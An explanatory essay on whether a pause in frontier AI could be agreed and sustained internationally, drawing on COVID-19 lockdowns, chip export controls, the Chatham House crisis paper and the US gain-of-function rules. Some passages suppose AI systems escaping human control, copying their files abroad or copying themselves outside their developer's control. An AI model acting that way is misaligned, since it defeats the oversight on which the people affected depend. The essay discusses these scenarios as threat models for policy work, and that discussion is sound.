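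Deterring such a cheat takes more and more monitoring, and in Gan's main example the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, it lasts 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts almost 32 months. Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. A treaty that limited the number of chips as well as their use should also make the agreement last longer.

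How states use a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. China's zero-COVID policy gave the government almost three years to prepare, but it ended the policy without enough antiviral drugs. AI developers could face a similar problem when a pause ends, because better chips would let them immediately train much stronger models. Critics also argue that safety researchers learn mainly by studying new models and would have little to study during a pause. Gan, by contrast, assumes that a year of safety research cuts the risk from any later system by almost two thirds. If the critics are right, a pause would mostly postpone the danger. But developers do not fully understand their existing models, so researchers would still have plenty to study.

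### Borders that stop people but not software

New Zealand, Samoa and Tonga protected themselves for a long time by closing their borders, whatever happened elsewhere. Closing borders can't protect a country from a dangerous AI system, because the system's files can be copied abroad in minutes, and a system that escaped human control could reach computers anywhere. The model therefore assigns a state no safety benefit if it pauses alone, but a safety benefit of 5 from a lockdown.

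Chips are harder to move than files, and training the most capable models takes large numbers of them, so governments can try to control the hardware. They have had mixed results so far. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei phones. It concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". Export controls can still delay a rival without stopping it, which is valuable in a race measured in months.

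### A few companies instead of billions of people

In other ways AI should be much easier to restrain than a virus. A lockdown works only if millions of people change what they do every day. Only a handful of companies decide whether to start the next big frontier training run, and they depend on even fewer chip makers. Roussel and colleagues think it reasonable to model just two states, because so much of the necessary computing power and talent is in the United States and China. The International Health Regulations, by comparison, have 196 parties.

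One government order can have a large effect in such a concentrated industry. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The department did not have to persuade the public or send out police. But the order stopped people from using finished models, which is easier to check than whether a company has stopped developing new ones. Anthropic also said the weakness that prompted the order could be reproduced in its rivals' systems.

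Frontier development also takes planning, whereas a virus spreads without anyone intending it. To train a frontier model, a company has to buy chips, secure electricity and run a data centre for weeks or months. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, which are easier to detect than an infected person with no symptoms. Governments could also draft the rules for a halt years before they needed them, while ministers in 2020 often wrote theirs in days.

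Having few parties matters even more for an AI pause because it tolerates fewer breaches than a lockdown. Lockdowns reduced infections even though many people broke the rules, because each contact avoided helped a little. A single secret project could defeat an AI pause, which makes it a weakest-link game of the kind that Caparrós and Finus saw in the pandemic. If each party is 95% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that two parties will both keep it, but only a 60% chance that ten all will. Similarly, in the laboratory experiments that first used the game with numbers from 1 to 7, large groups fell to the lowest number, but most pairs who stayed together learnt to choose 7.

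### No need to police private life

Lockdowns kept people from their jobs, schools and dying relatives, and were hardest on the poor. A pause in frontier AI would leave daily life almost unchanged, because people could keep using the models they already had. Governments would need much less cooperation from the public, so they would be less likely to face the weariness and protests that helped to end zero-COVID.

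The costs of pausing AI would fall mainly on developers, chip makers and their investors, who can afford lobbyists. Patients waiting for a treatment that AI might have found would also lose, though most would never know it. So a government that paused AI would probably face less public protest than one that ordered a lockdown, but more pressure from business.

Some opponents still fear that an international authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become a permanent tyranny. The pandemic gives them some support, since Singapore let police use contact-tracing data that ministers had promised to keep for health purposes. But most democracies gave up their emergency powers once the pandemic eased. The risk to privacy also depends on what inspectors have to look at. Monitoring a few hundred data centres is less intrusive than tracking everyone's movements. Monitoring research is more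 worrying, because officials would have to question scientists about their ideas.

### How long would these advantages last?

Open-weight models weaken the argument that AI is easy to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. No government can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. A company can also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei has suggested limiting distillation and chip exports because he doubts that a complete halt would last.

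Falling costs weaken it further. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If both trends continued, the cost of reproducing a given ability would fall by a factor of about four each year:

cost after t years = cost today / 4ᵗ

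A few companies can afford to train a $100 million model today. In five years, training the same model would cost about $100,000, which a great many people and small organisations can afford.

How much this matters depends on which systems are dangerous. If only systems far beyond today's frontier could escape human control, governments might need to watch only the largest data centres for many years. A pause would also slow the spread of new abilities, because smaller developers would have no stronger models to copy. But if a model slightly better than today's could help someone make a biological weapon, that ability will become cheap whatever happens at the frontier. Governments would then have to watch thousands of small operators, some of them running computers at home, and would lose most of the advantages they now have in controlling AI compared with a virus.

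## Would an AI disaster bring governments together?

Governments closed their countries in March 2020 after watching hospitals in northern Italy overflow. Advanced AI has not yet caused a comparable crisis, and some researchers think binding international rules will have to wait until it does. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) set out this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London international affairs institute. They do not want a disaster and call their approach second-best. Most of their advice is about what to prepare in case one happens.

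### Why agreement might need a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues see several obstacles to binding rules today. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has little reason to accept limits by treaty when it could impose them at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining its companies' models and training methods. Smaller powers care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, and governments disagree about basic facts.

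A crisis could make doing nothing look worse than an agreement. AI failures might freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon might pick the wrong target and start a war, or a system might escape human control. For a while, leaders could overrule the people who normally block new rules. They would have to act quickly, because public attention fades and industries reorganize their opposition.

According to the paper, whether leaders use this chance well depends on four factors. The first is framing, meaning whether people see the event as a shared international danger or as somebody's isolated failure. The second is legitimate authority, which means that someone can decide quickly and others will accept the decision. The third is existing institutions, such as laws, forums and emergency procedures, because officials have no time to build them. The fourth is whether the main players' incentives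 stay aligned long enough for the reforms to last.

Wilkinson and colleagues apply these factors to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked victims' files for ransom in May 2017. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by registering a web domain.

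| | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Experts understood how the panic spread between banks | Leaders described a global attack aimed at nobody in particular | Governments argued over the origin of the virus and who was to blame |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, working with private firms | Distrusted experts and a WHO that could not enforce anything |
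| Existing institutions | Strong | Good in Britain, but no international body had jurisdiction | Already weakened |
| Incentives | All major economies were losing money | The damage was random and could hit anyone | Governments competed for vaccines |
| Result | Stricter bank rules and a new Financial Stability Board | Reforms in Britain, few elsewhere | Little lasting international machinery |

They conclude that AI governance must avoid repeating the failure of the COVID-19 response. Governments would be most likely to cooperate after a disaster that has an obvious cause and hurts all the major powers about equally, in a field such as finance where people already trust the experts.

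### How much can three crises prove?

The research draws on published material and interviews with crisis experts in 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three cases for their variety and say they did not attempt a comprehensive survey. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. So the cases cannot show which factor mattered most, or whether all four are needed. To find out how often disasters produce agreements, researchers would also have to count disasters that led to no agreement and agreements reached without a disaster.

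Some of the contrasts between the financial crisis and COVID-19 are also weaker than they look. The financial crisis did not hurt everyone equally, since China and India kept growing at about 8 or 9% in 2009, and many governments blamed American banks for it. During COVID-19, the world already had an institution, the WHO, and a binding treaty with 196 parties. If the WHO counts as a missing foundation because it performed badly, then this factor can't predict whether governments will coordinate, because it is judged by the outcome.

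The results are hard to rank too. Basel III, the main international banking standard from the financial crisis, has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it into law. WannaCry led to almost no international rules. After COVID-19, the supposed failure of coordination, states did amend a binding treaty, although they left out most of the demanding commitments.

Of the factors that might help governments coordinate after a disaster, existing institutions have the best support. In March 2020 the major central banks expanded their dollar swap lines within days, using contracts that dated from the financial crisis, while health ministries had nothing similar to activate. Because both were responding to the same emergency, this comparison is more persuasive than one between a bank panic and a computer virus. It supports preparing institutions in advance, whether or not a disaster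 is also needed to bring governments together.

### What AI safety writers concluded in 2020

People who worried about AI began to treat the pandemic as evidence almost immediately. Axios published *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) in March, just after the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had estimated a one in six chance this century of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that could destroy humanity's future. Axios thought the failure to prepare for COVID-19 was a bad sign for how the world would handle such dangers.

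Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a more specific argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A "slow takeoff" means that AI transforms the world gradually enough for people to see it coming. Under the definition she used, the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff therefore means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

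Krakovna argued that governments had three advantages with COVID-19 that make many people find a slow AI takeoff reassuring, and that most governments wasted them. They could learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. They had experience of SARS, but COVID-19 differed from it in important ways, such as spreading through people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who acted before there was a consensus risked looking hysterical. Krakovna saw little reason to expect governments to handle a less familiar danger better, since they had not taken cheap precautions against one that experts had described for years.

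Most governments acted on COVID-19 within about two months, when patients were filling hospitals. That would be quick enough if AI took years to become dangerous, but such a slow takeoff might never produce as clear a sign of danger.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that preparation was poor but proposes that governments and individuals react to immediate danger more strongly than pessimists assume, even when they have planned nothing. It calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, roughly "we who are about to die don't want to", after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel. Many well-informed people had been too pessimistic about the pandemic. One forecast from 1 March expected between 190 and 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown,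 but compliance was higher than expected. Ord, whom the essay quotes, was also encouraged by the drastic measures and the public's support for them.

A late reaction works only if the danger grows slowly enough. Suppose each patient would normally infect 3.5 others and a lockdown cuts that by 80%, to 0.7, about what European lockdowns achieved. The outbreak then shrinks. If each patient would normally infect eight others, the same reduction leaves 1.6, and the outbreak keeps growing. If the normal figure is two, it leaves 0.4, and the outbreak ends quickly even if the government has wasted a month. The essay describes a hypothetical AI crisis that builds over a couple of years, while nobody learns from small disasters and officials insist all is well. Then opinion suddenly turns and governments ban further development, either just in time or just too late.

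Readers found two weaknesses in this hopeful account. One pointed out that people who stayed at home in 2020 were mainly protecting themselves, so they may not react the same way when their safety depends on what others do. This objection is strong because it also applies to governments. A country that imposes a lockdown protects itself, but it may not be able to do so by pausing AI alone. Another reader thought a last-minute ban would last several years at most, because researchers would keep finding ways to build powerful systems with less computing power.

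Krakovna and the essay's author largely agree that governments prepared badly and then reacted strongly. Both were describing national decisions, though, and a country can react strongly without agreeing on anything with its neighbours.

### Gain-of-function research as a test

If disasters lead to rules, the pandemic should have led to rules on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Nobody has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but many people, including President Trump, think it did, and the possibility alone might have been reason enough to act. When Krakovna reviewed her post after Omicron appeared, she knew of no significant new effort to ban this research. Nate Soares made the same complaint in 2022.

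The United States has since changed its rules twice. In May 2024 the Biden administration tightened reviews of federally funded experiments in response to the pandemic and concerns about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the new rules an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

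Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 120 days on 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that he also moved to cut off federal money for this research and implied that it might have caused the pandemic. Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

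The White House finally approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, six and a half years after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency. The policy, published by the United States Government (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, or recreating an extinct one.
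- It could have "significant negative societal consequences".

Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might qualify. If it might, an independent board reviews it before any agency can fund it. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours, and failure to recognise and report such work can lead to a loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. These checks are much stronger than any the IHR impose on governments.

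But the ban covers only federally funded research. Officials will "explore" how to deal with private laboratories, and the policy merely encourages other countries to stop. It also forbids funding for life-science research in countries or institutions that the US government considers a concern. The United States has therefore responded to a pandemic that began in China partly by cutting scientific ties, rather than by seeking common rules with the Chinese government.

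Scientists have criticised the wording of the new rules. Lipsitch, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thought the new ones could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the broad categories could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

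These suspensions last until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up their reviews. The policy text allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. However, Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, gives 120 days, and CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, expected the policy to take effect in mid-November. NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, has also proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards.

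Soares was too pessimistic about what one government might eventually do, but so far he has been right about a worldwide ban. National action was also possible without the pandemic. The American government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments from 2014 to 2017, after a series of nonfatal accidents at federal laboratories.

### An agreement without a disaster

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, though no AI catastrophe had forced them to. Six months earlier, Wilkinson and colleagues had overstated the effects of the two countries' rivalry when they wrote that it had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill and was preventing new forums for dealing with shared risks.

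The agreement followed weeks of alarm. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned over safety that month and another put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI. Frightening forecasts from people close to the technology can apparently give governments some of the push to cooperate that a disaster would.

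They have not yet required a major sacrifice from either side. A warning channel lets both sides keep all their chips, models and military options, and Trump was still telling reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Wilkinson and colleagues had allowed for limited cooperation on narrow matters, so a warning channel does not contradict their main claim, which is about binding rules.

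But the same paper includes a counterexample, the 2016 Kigali Amendment. Governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators that strongly warm the climate. The agreement is binding and restricts a profitable industry, and no sudden disaster preceded it. Manufacturers had alternatives to sell, though, so the sacrifice was much smaller than giving up the most advanced AI would be. A disaster is therefore not always necessary, but it may be for an agreement that requires rivals to give up something they badly want.

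A disaster might also speed up the race, for example if one country used AI to cripple another's power grid. In the previous section's model of two rival states, with a safety benefit of 10, an accident that convinced both governments that the danger was twice as great would lower the threshold for pausing from 70% to 35%, which could bring them together. But after an attack, the victim might conclude that falling behind is more dangerous than it had thought. If its loss from pausing alone doubled from 4 to 8 and nothing else changed, its threshold would rise from 70% to about 79%.

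### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before a crisis. States would settle the scope, main duties and wording early, and leave modules that they could adapt to the crisis. Two earlier cases support this approach. A full draft of the Kigali Amendment existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it, and after the Chernobyl accident, previously published guidelines helped states conclude two conventions within months.

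The proposal's weakness is that, to make drafting easier, governments would postpone difficult questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the costs. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement did much the same when they moved the exchange of pathogen samples for vaccines into an annex, and they are still arguing about it. A draft without the difficult questions would save weeks of work on the rest. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence addresses enforcement, but no government has negotiated it, so nobody knows which parts the United States or China would accept.

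Another proposal is to agree on triggers, red lines that automatically set off a response when crossed. COVID-19 shows why the response has to be automatic. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but most governments did very little for the next month because the declaration required almost nothing of them. Bank regulation has a better trigger. Since the financial crisis, international regulators have scored the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and banks that score above a threshold must hold extra capital. An AI trigger could work similarly. For example, if a model were found to have copied itself outside its developer's control, the developer would have to shut it down while investigators examined it. Developers would need to build and test a way to shut models down beforehand.

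National AI safety and security institutes would become the technical authorities in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest teams of experts from several allied countries who could respond together. The WannaCry attack is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because people trusted Britain's cyber security centre even though it was new. But the institutes have little money compared with the companies they would have to overrule. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which is less than major laboratories spend in a week, according to the Chatham House paper. Allied teams would also be of limited help in a crisis between the United States and China, because each side would need evidence that the other could believe.

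That evidence would be easier to get if governments agreed on access beforehand. After an AI disaster, the records of what a system had done would probably be on one company's servers, and one government would control access to them, as China's did with the early patient records in Wuhan. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations to establish causes. They mostly have allies in mind, but the investigations would be most valuable if rivals took part and had promised to preserve and share the records before anyone knew whom the records would embarrass.

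Direct lines between governments are the cheapest way to prepare for an AI disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. But a government can still refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exchanges and joint exercises might make a refusal less likely, since officials would already know one another and have practised what to say.

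### Rules made in a hurry

Governments can write bad rules when they are frightened. The freeze on tuberculosis studies may be an example, even though that policy took more than a year to write. After an AI disaster, ministers might have only days. They could ban harmless research, miss the systems that caused the damage, or give security agencies powers that have little to do with the disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often lead to new rules but not reliably to good ones, and they see this as a reason to prepare. They want courts and the public to be able to scrutinise any emergency powers.

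Preparation also carries a risk, because whoever has a draft ready may get it adopted whether or not it fits. One reader of the "test-run" essay said that leaders in a crisis grab whatever policies are "lying around", and saw this as a reason to do policy work early. It is also a reason to publish drafts while critics still have time to challenge them. Otherwise the countries and companies that have the resources to prepare will write the rules for everyone else. Poorer countries had little say in the banking reforms after 2008, even though the financial crisis had hurt them too.

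Bad emergency rules can also outlive the emergency. In 2020, governments copied their neighbours' restrictions much more readily than their reopenings. Expiry dates don't reliably prevent this. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set one of its most disputed surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept extending that power, which lapsed only in March 2020.
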